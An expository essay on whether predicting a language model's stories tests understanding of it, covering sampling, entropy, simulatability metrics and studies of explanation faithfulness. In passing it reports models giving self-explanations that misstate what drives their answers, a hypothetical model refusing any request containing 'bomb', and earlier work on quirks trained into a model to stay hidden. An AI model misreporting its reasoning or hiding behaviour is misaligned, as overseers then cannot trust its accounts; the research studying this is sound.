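# Can understanding of a language model's creative writing be tested by prediction?

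## What it means to predict what a language model will write

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, how likely each word is to follow the words before it. People use these programs to write fiction and poetry, among other things. Suppose someone asks a model for a short story about a lighthouse. It might write about a retired keeper who still climbs the stairs every evening, although the lamp has run on a timer for years. Given exactly the same request again, it might write about a girl who rows out to the rock to look for her brother. Both stories could be good and both would fit the request, but they might not share a single sentence.

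A request for a story settles very little of what the story will contain. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) distinguish open-ended generation, such as story writing, from directed generation, such as translation or summarisation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes a story's prompt as only a "soft constraint" on what can plausibly follow.

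This complicates a common test of understanding, in which researchers check whether their explanation of a model's behaviour lets someone predict what the model will do in a new case. If the task is to add two numbers, there is an answer to predict. With the lighthouse story, it is unclear whether a correct prediction must give the exact words, the keeper, the ending, or only the fact that the sea appears. A person who did foresee the story might also conclude that it was not very creative, but that is a separate question from whether they understood the model.

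### How a model produces a text

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes fresh probabilities for the next position, and the loop runs until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. The exact sequence of words that results is a continuation of the prompt, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

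P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after the words "The keeper", a model allows only three next words: "climbed" with probability 1/2, "waited" with 1/4 and "slept" with 1/4. If "slowly" follows "climbed" with probability 1/10, the pair "climbed slowly" has probability 1/20. Each further word multiplies this probability by a number that is almost always below one, so a long text is very unlikely even if every word in it is likely. A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all the continuations it could produce.

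Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the sampler draws a token. The sampler divides every score by the temperature t, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 0.5, the keeper climbs with probability 2/3 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 1/6. At t = 2, the probabilities are about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that a temperature of zero always picks the top token, while an infinite temperature makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. Two other common settings cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

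Programs choose tokens at random partly because searching for the most probable text can produce repetitive writing. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, using a search that kept many partial texts at once and extended the most probable. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next. Human prose moves between words that the model rates as likely and words that it rates as unlikely. But sampling from the full distribution gave gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together took up too much of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which excludes such tokens. GPT-2 is now obsolete, and later chat models leave far fewer improbable tokens to exclude, but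 the finding still matters for prediction because the most probable text, though the best single guess about what a model will write, can look nothing like what sampling usually produces.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes all its numbers from one starting number, the seed. If the model, prompt, settings and seed are the same, and the arithmetic gives the same results every time, the model will always write the same text. Anyone who can reproduce these conditions can predict the lighthouse story by running the program, without understanding the model.

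Even this replay can fail in practice. OpenAI offered developers a seed setting and promised its best effort to repeat outputs, but warned that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft's documentation shows one story request run three times with the seed 42. In two of the resulting stories about how the universe began, a tiny point of light suddenly appears, and the stories diverge in the next sentence.

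In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines explained in a post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round off after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers changes the last digits of the result. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects that order, so other people's requests can occasionally change which token the model ranks highest. The company asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were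 identical. The remaining randomness can therefore be removed, though the model then runs more slowly.

Outsiders can seldom control the random draws, and what control they have seems to be shrinking. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-k and nucleus settings. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that one of the company's interfaces has no seed setting and that another is phasing it out, though a forum post is weak evidence of a company's policy. Still, someone trying to predict a commercial model's story usually knows the prompt, perhaps something about the model, and nothing about the draws.

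### The arithmetic of exact prediction

Entropy measures how well such a person could do at best. It is the average uncertainty of a distribution, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The keeper's next word has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to about 1.25 bits, and raising it to 2 increases it to about 1.56. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies at each step, each averaged over the ways the text might have gone up to that point. A forecaster's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the text the model wrote. However well forecasters understand the model, their average log loss cannot fall below the text's entropy unless they know the random draws.

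Suppose the lighthouse story is 260 tokens long, roughly 200 words, and averages 1 bit per token. The total is 260 bits, so a typical continuation has a probability near 2⁻²⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) proves a simplified form of the theorem behind the word "typical". On average, the surprise of the token drawn at each step, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, equals the entropy of that step. The deviations at different steps are uncorrelated, so they tend to cancel, and the chance that their average over n tokens exceeds any fixed amount shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The average surprise per token in a long sample is therefore usually close to the average entropy of the steps that produced it. In outputs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the two closed as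 the texts grew longer.

The same work helps show whether 1 bit per token is a sensible figure. Yang and colleagues report a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would carry the same average uncertainty. A factor of 2 corresponds to 1 bit. They had one openly released series of models write stories from eleven human-written plots. The base model, which had only learned to continue text, had a branching factor of 4.05, or about 2 bits per token. Training on example answers, an early stage in turning a base model into an assistant, lowered the factor to 2.35. Two common methods of further training on preferences between answers each lowered it to 2.17, or 1.1 bits. At that rate, 260 tokens carry about 290 bits, so a typical story of that length has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷. Yang and colleagues treat their absolute values as lower bounds because a limited number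 of samples misses rare continuations and they also cut off the least likely tokens at each step.

These are small open models, and a current commercial model may well have less entropy per token. But entropy would have to fall drastically to make exact prediction feasible. Even at a tenth of a bit per token, the 260-token story would have a typical probability of about one in 67 million.

A forecaster could predict the single most likely text instead of a typical one. How much this helps depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 80% and three others share the rest equally, which gives an entropy of just over 1 bit per token. A 260-token text that takes the most likely token every time then has a probability of 0.8²⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵. This is far higher than the 10⁻⁷⁸ for a typical text, but still too low for the prediction to be useful.

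The total number of bits doesn't show where in the text the uncertainty lies, which matters more for understanding. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions over two-token texts. In one, each token is a free choice between two options. In the other, the first token is a free choice among four and determines the second. Both carry 2 bits, but in the second case a person who learns the first token knows the whole text. A story could be like that to some degree if an early decision, such as who dies, fixed much of what came later.

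Entropy also includes differences that no reader would care about. If a model is equally likely to write "lamp" or "light" in a sentence that means the same either way, the choice adds one bit and halves the probability of guessing the exact wording. An unknown part of the 260 bits comes from such choices. Failing to predict the exact wording is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't understand the story. Even a person with perfect knowledge of the model would fail, so a test on exact wording could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

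### Two questions

The prediction criterion is the claim that an explanation of a system is good to the extent that it lets someone predict how the system will behave in new cases. Machine-learning researchers use a measurable version called simulatability, which is how well an observer given an explanation can predict a model's outputs. The explanations are often mechanistic, meaning they describe the internal parts and steps that cause an output. A mechanistic explanation of the lighthouse story might identify activity inside the model that represents drowning, show that this activity arises before the model writes the first sentence, and show that the brother survives when researchers suppress it.

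Predicting what a language model will write is different from understanding how it works. A reader who has seen fifty lighthouse stories from one model may notice that the keeper is nearly always a widower, and may predict the next one correctly without knowing anything about the model's mechanism. Even a researcher who knew how every part of the model works could not predict the sampler's random choices.

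Creativity also needs a working definition, and the usual one requires novelty and value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists accept it so widely that they call it the standard definition. It requires novelty because copying isn't creative, and value because a meaningless string of letters can be new. The work only has to be new to its creator, which the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes from being new in all of history. Newton's calculus was therefore creative even if Leibniz invented it first. Some philosophers drop the value requirement, and others add requirements such as surprise, spontaneity or agency.

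Whether prediction is a fair test of how well somebody understands a model's creative writing is a separate question from whether passing that test shows that the writing was not creative. The first question concerns an explanation and the people who use it, while the second concerns the text and the process that produced it, and answering one does not settle the other. Someone might accept a correct prediction of the brother's death as evidence of understanding and still consider the story creative, while someone else might refuse to call any predictable story creative and also doubt that the person who predicted it had understood anything.

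Some hold that understanding a model means being able to predict it. Others keep prediction as the test but apply it to output distributions, constraints and structural choices such as the ending. Still others hold that one can explain a creative text without having been able to predict it. There is also disagreement about creativity. Some hold that successfully predicting a text counts against its being creative, an inference called deflation, while others hold that a text can be both predictable and creative.

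## The view that understanding a model means being able to predict it

An explanation of a language model's behaviour usually can't be checked against the true cause, because the true cause is unknown. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for testing explanations by prediction. In one of its examples, a short program contains a function that, given the numbers 10 and 2, returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, put the top of the range too low in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent that investigated the error blamed the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", which suggest a range. This explanation predicted that neutral names would remove the error, so it would have been shown wrong if the error had persisted. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only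 1 of 30 attempts.

The same check works on fiction. In another of these investigations, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent attributed this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the request. When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

Defenders of the prediction criterion value a test that explanations can fail, because a bad explanation can sound excellent. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no. On a set of yes/no questions, predictions that people drew from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' answers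 about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with how well it predicted those answers (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between one rater and another). Prediction accuracy did distinguish good explanations from bad ones, falling from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model argue for an answer it had rejected.

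The distinction between a convincing explanation and an accurate one doesn't depend on these old models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility, how sensible an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, how well it reflects what the model did. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence.

Many people also want an explanation of a model so that they can predict what it will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that truthfully reports that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The policy would be foolish, but a safety auditor who knew about it could tell that the model would refuse harmless questions about bath bombs and answer dangerous ones that avoided the word. A children's publisher that drafts stories with a model similarly needs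 to know which requests will produce a story in which a character drowns. An elegant account of the model's style is of little use to the publisher without that information.

### From forward to counterfactual simulation

The test is older than chat models. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two versions in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one.

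In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) reversed the counterfactual version, so that researchers changed the input and users predicted what the model would do. Later work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses the term this way. For the lighthouse story, forward simulation would mean reading the prompt and an explanation and predicting whether the brother drowns. Counterfactual simulation would mean reading the story in which he drowns, then predicting whether he would still drown if the prompt had asked for a story for five-year-olds.

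Hase and Bansal had users predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and collected 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. They also tried to prevent users from succeeding just by answering each question correctly, because a good model is usually right, and a user who knows the subject can often predict its outputs without knowing anything about the model.

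### How a current test works

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested models' explanations of their own answers. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. The researchers then picked a similar patient from the same dataset, who differed in at most two features. A second model saw the first patient, the first model's answer and the new patient, and predicted what the first model would say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then gave its answer on the new patient, and the researchers counted how often the second model had been right.

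The simplest score is the difference between the two accuracies. But a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the difference by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the normalised gain is 25%, because the predictor makes a quarter fewer errors. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

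The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. On average, every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% when normalised. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

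Some of the remaining error came from randomness in the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B many times and calculated that a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Randomness therefore prevents perfect prediction even when there are only two possible answers, but most of the shortfall here had other causes.

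Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage in self-prediction. Most of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured remained even when the explanation came from a model with no access to the inner workings of the one it was explaining. An explanation can therefore support good predictions without describing the mechanism behind the model's behaviour.

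People may gain less than these figures suggest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, too small a difference to rely on. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed correct predictions because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. When language models did the predicting, explanations improved accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without them. A study that used only the weaker model would have made the explanations look far more useful than they were to people.

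### Passing the test without understanding

An explanation can pass a prediction test most easily by giving away the answer. If someone explains that the model had the brother drown because it was building towards a drowning, a reader can predict the drowning without learning anything about why it happened. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that explanations written by people usually give away the answer. A simulator, the person or program that makes the predictions, could recover the answer from the explanation alone in about 85% of cases in a dataset of commonsense questions and 97% in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

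They don't regard a leaking explanation as necessarily a bad one, since it may also contain real information. Their score instead separates the cases where the simulator can name the output from the explanation alone from the cases where it can't. Within each group they compute how much the explanation improves on predictions from the input alone, and then average the two results:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain in leaking cases + gain in non-leaking cases)

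Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 45 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The ordinary gain is 37 points, mostly because leaks are common. The adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 25. Leaks still contribute to it, but an explainer can't raise it just by leaking more often. Counterfactual tests also offer some protection, because an explanation of one output doesn't usually state the output for a different input.

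Subtracting the accuracy the simulator achieves from the input alone also accounts for the possibility that it doesn't need the explanation. This matters more now that researchers often replace human simulators with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, which meant a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a simulator that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored over 70%. It must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions.

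Adding explanations changed little. For one group of medical professions, one method associated dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the category. The simulator averaged 71.2% with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, though they note that their results don't prove the explanations go unused. The explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the task was harder to solve directly.

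One remedy is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues tested this with a sham explanation that only named the category, pairing "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon", for example. The sham beat every genuine method, though it revealed nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. The researchers recommend including such a sham as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes.

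The same problem would arise with stories. A language model asked to predict another model's lighthouse story might do well by predicting what it would write itself. Its success would then show that the two models write similarly, regardless of how good an explanation it had been given.

### The copy problem

A more basic difficulty is that, if prediction is all that matters, the best explanation of a model is a copy of it. A researcher who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can in principle rerun it from the same seed and predict every word of the lighthouse story, with a log loss of zero. But the researcher would learn nothing about the story from this that they wouldn't learn by reading it.

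Requiring predictions about new cases, as the prediction criterion does, doesn't rule out the copy, because it handles every other prompt equally well. Even without the seed, the copy gives the exact probability of every next token, and no forecaster can do better without knowing the random draws.

Chen and colleagues point out that if an explanation is faithful whenever some predictor can recover the model's outputs from it, then the model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation. Raw weights are useless to a person, so Chen and colleagues require the predictor to be human. Karvonen and colleagues use AI predictors but don't let them rerun the model on an edited prompt or change its internal activity, because that would mean running the experiment whose result the predictors are supposed to predict.

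Defenders of the criterion therefore have to say more about what counts as a prediction. They can start by requiring the predictor to be simpler than the model, which rules out a copy of the model. But a smaller network trained to imitate the model would meet this requirement, and it might be just as hard to understand.

The person who is said to understand the model must also be able to use the predictor. If the claim is that an editor understands how the model ends its stories, the editor has to predict the endings, with whatever notes and time the test allows. A high score from an AI simulator isn't enough to show that the editor can do this. In Hong and Roth's study, the AI judge made the same yes/no predictions as the human participants only about 60% of the time. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) claims only that software simulators do relatively well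 with explanations that help people and relatively badly with those that don't. That would make them useful for choosing which explanations to try on people.

Even a simple predictor that the editor can use might teach the editor nothing, since anyone can predict that a lighthouse story will mention the sea. The explanation must therefore lead to better predictions than the same person would make without it. Suppose the brother drowns in 90% of a model's stories. An editor who doesn't know this and gives the drowning a probability of 50% has a log loss of 1 bit. After a good explanation, the editor says 90%, and the expected loss falls by 0.53 bits to 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. A copy of the model would also reach 0.47 bits, so the other two requirements are still needed to distinguish the explanation from a copy.

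Tools for interpreting a model may not improve predictions over a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues turned their investigations of Gemma-3-27B into 1,294 claims that a specific edit to a prompt would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the original prompt and response alone or with a tool that reads Gemma's internal activity. One tool answers questions about that activity, another describes it in prose, and the third lists the concepts that seem to be active. None of the three tools improved the predictions. They usually revealed both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never that one caused the other.

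A strict defender of this view would conclude that the tools added no understanding of these behaviours. That goes a little too far, because the tools had helped in earlier studies, where investigators had to find a quirk that researchers had trained a model to hide. Nobody knows how many of the new claims could have been predicted without running the experiment. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that seeing inside a model amounts to understanding what it will do.

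### What a strict defender says about a story

A strict defender of this view holds stories to the same standard as arithmetic. If someone explains that the brother drowns because the story is about the harm that waiting can do, but could have explained his rescue just as readily, the explanation gives no reason to expect one ending over the other. To the defender, it may be good literary criticism, but it doesn't show an understanding of the model. The defender can also accept that where only a random draw settled the wording, as with "lamp" and "light", there is nothing further to understand.

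Other choices seem to fall outside the test because they are too sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose protagonist changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. They removed such cases from their main evaluation because they didn't expect anything a reader could currently say about the model to predict them. A strict defender of the view would have to say that nobody yet understands why the character is called Sarah. This position is consistent, but it means that a high score on the remaining cases may be little evidence of how well anyone understands the parts of a story that are most sensitive to small changes.

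Even when an explanation yields a prediction, the prediction can be hard to score. Chen and colleagues restricted their experiments to tasks with a fixed set of answers and acknowledged that open-ended writing posed a problem. If a model explains that names are important in a summary, many different summaries will fit that explanation. A person who understands it perfectly will still write a different summary from the model's, which makes it hard to define a correct guess. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit and colleagues, 2025) has since extended work on simulatability to generation tasks, beginning with summaries and medical advice.

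Chen and colleagues suggested that observers could instead try to pick the model's real output from fakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already counted a similar task, telling a model's true output from a corrupted one, as a form of forward simulation. For the lighthouse story, an observer might learn that the model lets the brother die whenever a child narrates. If the observer then saw four stories narrated by a child, and the brother died in only one, they could pick out the model's story without predicting any of its sentences.

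The result depends heavily on the fakes. If another author wrote them, the observer might recognise the model's prose style and ignore the explanation, so a second group would have to attempt the task without it. If the fakes are further samples from the same model and prompt, all four stories come from the same distribution, so an observer who doesn't know the random draws will be right a quarter of the time on average, however well they understand the model. The fakes have to contradict the explanation, as Chen and colleagues recognised, but they should otherwise be as much like the model's own work as possible.

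Picking one story out of four equally likely candidates supplies only 2 of the roughly 260 bits of information in the text. The test can show that an observer knows whether the brother dies, but it leaves nearly everything else about the story untested. Whoever designs the fake stories must decide in advance which differences between stories an explanation should predict.

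## The view that distributions, constraints and structure are the right things to predict

Someone who can't predict a single sentence of the lighthouse story may still know that the brother drowns nine times out of ten. On a second view of the prediction criterion, a good explanation should give this kind of knowledge. People who hold this view still want explanations to predict new cases correctly, but they ask only for predictions that someone could get right without knowing the random draws.

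### Targets from strict to loose

The strictest target is the exact text, which nobody can reliably predict without knowing the random draws as well as the model.

A forecaster who aims at the full output distribution doesn't need to know the draws, but must give every possible continuation the same probability that the model gives it. Nobody could write such a list down, and in practice the only way to match it is to run the model or a copy of it. The full distribution does contain the answer to every looser question about the same prompt. For example, adding up the probabilities of all the texts in which the brother drowns gives the probability that he drowns:

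P(he drowns) = Σ P(text), over every text in which he drowns

There are too many texts to compute this sum exactly, but researchers can estimate it by sampling a few hundred stories and counting the drownings.

The drowning is a structural choice, meaning one that shapes the whole text, like the choice of a main character or a central metaphor. A forecaster predicts such a choice by giving a probability to each option, perhaps 90% that the brother drowns, 8% that he survives and 2% that his fate is never revealed. The forecast succeeds if the options occur in those proportions in new samples.

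A forecaster can make a still looser prediction by claiming only that the text will meet a constraint, such as a rhyme scheme or a death at sea, without saying how likely any particular text is. The prediction is correct if the model's text meets the constraint. If the forecaster gives a probability, it should match the share of texts that meet the constraint over many samples.

A forecaster can also predict how any of these will change when the prompt changes. Predicting how the full distribution will change is as hard as predicting the distribution itself. But someone might correctly predict that the brother will drown less often in stories for five-year-olds without knowing how often he drowns in either version. This prediction is loose, but it requires some knowledge of what the ending depends on. Counting drownings in fifty stories from one prompt gives no reason to expect a different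 frequency from another prompt.

### Scoring a forecast

A single story can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster says 90% and the brother lives, the forecast may still have been perfect. Log loss deals with this by averaging the forecaster's penalties over many stories. If the model's true probabilities are p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is:

−Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

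The first term on the right is the entropy of what the forecaster is predicting, and it comes entirely from the random draws. The second, called relative entropy, measures the forecaster's error. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does best by stating them.

Each target therefore has its own floor. In the lighthouse story, the floor is about 260 bits for the exact wording and 0.47 bits for whether the brother drowns. If a forecaster's loss on the drowning averages 0.6 bits, it is 0.13 bits above the floor, and only this excess is evidence against their understanding of the model.

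Calibration is a weaker requirement. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose the brother in a model's stories always drowns when a child narrates and always survives when an adult does, and half the prompts ask for a child narrator. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but loses 1 bit per story, while one who knows the rule loses nothing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online article about predicting the behaviour of a cleverer agent, has a similar example from chess, in which anyone who gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5% is certain to be calibrated.

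Calibration can also change sharply when a forecast changes by an amount that hardly matters. A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagined a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. A forecast of 50% for each side is calibrated, because exactly half of the 50% predictions come true. A forecast of 49.9% heads and 50.1% tails is badly calibrated, because the 49.9% predictions come true 99% of the time. Yet the expected log loss rises only from 1 bit to 1.003 bits. Good calibration is worth having, but it shows little about how much a forecaster knows.

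### A worked example: metaphors for time

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected answers simple enough to score by hand for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a paper in a dispute about how similar language models' outputs are. They gave 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. The vehicle of a metaphor is the thing to which it compares its subject, such as the river in "time is a river". Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, labelled the vehicles in nearly all of the 750 answers. As a check, a separate AI reader that saw only the texts relabelled 100 of them. The main vehicle it named was among the original labels every time, allowing for synonyms.

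Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from, and one made a comparison but made no claim about time. The other 617 each used a single metaphor. Of these, 525 (85.1%) used a river, 32 a pickpocket, 24 a weaver, 22 a sculptor, and 14 one of seven rarer metaphors.

The entropy of these shares over all eleven vehicles is 0.96 bits. Schaeffer and colleagues report an effective number of vehicles of 1.86, meaning that the answers are about as varied as if they were spread evenly over 1.86 vehicles. This corresponds to an entropy of log₂ 1.86, or 0.90 bits, which is slightly lower than 0.96 because they treat the seven rare vehicles as one category.

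If the 617 answers stand for the true distribution, six possible forecasts have the following expected losses:

| Forecast | How often the top choice is right | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 11 vehicles | 9.1% (picking at random) | 3.46 bits |
| River 50%, the other ten 5% each | 85.1% | 1.50 bits |
| River 85%, the other ten 1.5% each | 85.1% | 1.10 bits |
| River 99%, the other ten 0.1% each | 85.1% | 1.50 bits |
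| Always river | 85.1% | infinite |
| The actual shares | 85.1% | 0.96 bits |

The five forecasts that favour river all have the same accuracy. Under log loss, giving river 99% is about as bad as giving it 50%, and someone who knows only river's true share and spreads the rest evenly comes within 0.14 bits of the lowest possible loss.

A forecast of "always river" is right 85.1% of the time, but it gives every other answer zero probability. The infinite penalty is reasonable because about one answer in seven is something else. Sensible forecasters leave a little probability for outcomes they haven't seen. Fire, for example, appeared in 45 of the menu answers but in none of the 617, so a forecast limited to the eleven observed vehicles would rule it out.

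The floor of 0.96 bits was calculated for the pool of 15 models and may not describe any one of them. If one model always wrote about rivers and another always wrote about weavers, their combined answers would vary, but a forecaster who knew which model had answered would have no uncertainty. Telling forecasters which model wrote each answer cannot raise the average floor and may lower it. Leaving out the menus also skews the pool, because three of the Google models answered with a menu more than 80% of the time and so supply few of the 617 answers. The floor also depends on how coarse the labels are, and would change if they counted ocean and tide as river or divided river into several vehicles.

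In the same work, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that five rewordings of the prompt would make the answers more varied, and they finalized the rewordings before collecting any results. One asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. They tried the rewordings on twelve topics, including time, and measured variety mainly with numerical representations of the texts' meaning. Each rewording gave more varied answers than the plain prompt in about 80% to 92% of 108 comparisons.

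Labels of the main idea in each answer gave a less clear result. Among the answers that the labeller could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers had predicted only the direction of the change, not its size, and even this very loose prediction was only partly successful.

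### Predicting a set of outputs

Someone predicting a metaphor can list its likely vehicles, but most features of a long text have too many possibilities to list. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* has the observer predict a set of outputs instead. Suppose a model summarises a news article and explains that a summary should include the key event. Given a new article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, the observer can't predict the summary's wording but can narrow the possible summaries to those that mention the ceremony.

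Since nobody can list every member of such a set, Limpijankit and colleagues break the explanation e into small units of information. For a new input x′, the observer's inferred set is:

h(x′) = {o : every unit of e that appears in x′ also appears in o}

Here o stands for any possible output. An explanation counts as applying to the new input only if all its units appear there. A good explanation should apply to many different inputs and give correct predictions about them, which the researchers call generality and precision:

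generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of new inputs to which the explanation applies

precision = the share of those new inputs for which the model's actual output falls inside h(x′)

The precision they report is more lenient than this definition. For each new input, they calculate:

reported precision = units of the explanation found in the output ÷ all units of the explanation

If an explanation has four units and the new summary contains three of them, the summary lies outside the inferred set, so it scores 0 under the strict definition but 0.75 under the reported measure. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that eight outputs in ten were as the observer expected.

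The researchers applied the method to news summaries and to answers to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs and explanations, made up three new inputs for each explanation, and split the explanations into units. Students then checked which units appeared in the new inputs and outputs. For news summaries, precision was 0.81 when the model explained before writing the summary and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For medical answers, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. The summary explanations also applied to a wider range of inputs, with a generality of about 0.5, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for the medical ones.

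A larger evaluation of three models, which used GPT-4 Turbo in place of the students, gave the same ordering. On summaries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.93 when it explained first, GPT-4 reached 0.84 and Llama 3.3 reached 0.74. None of the three exceeded 0.66 on medical suggestions.

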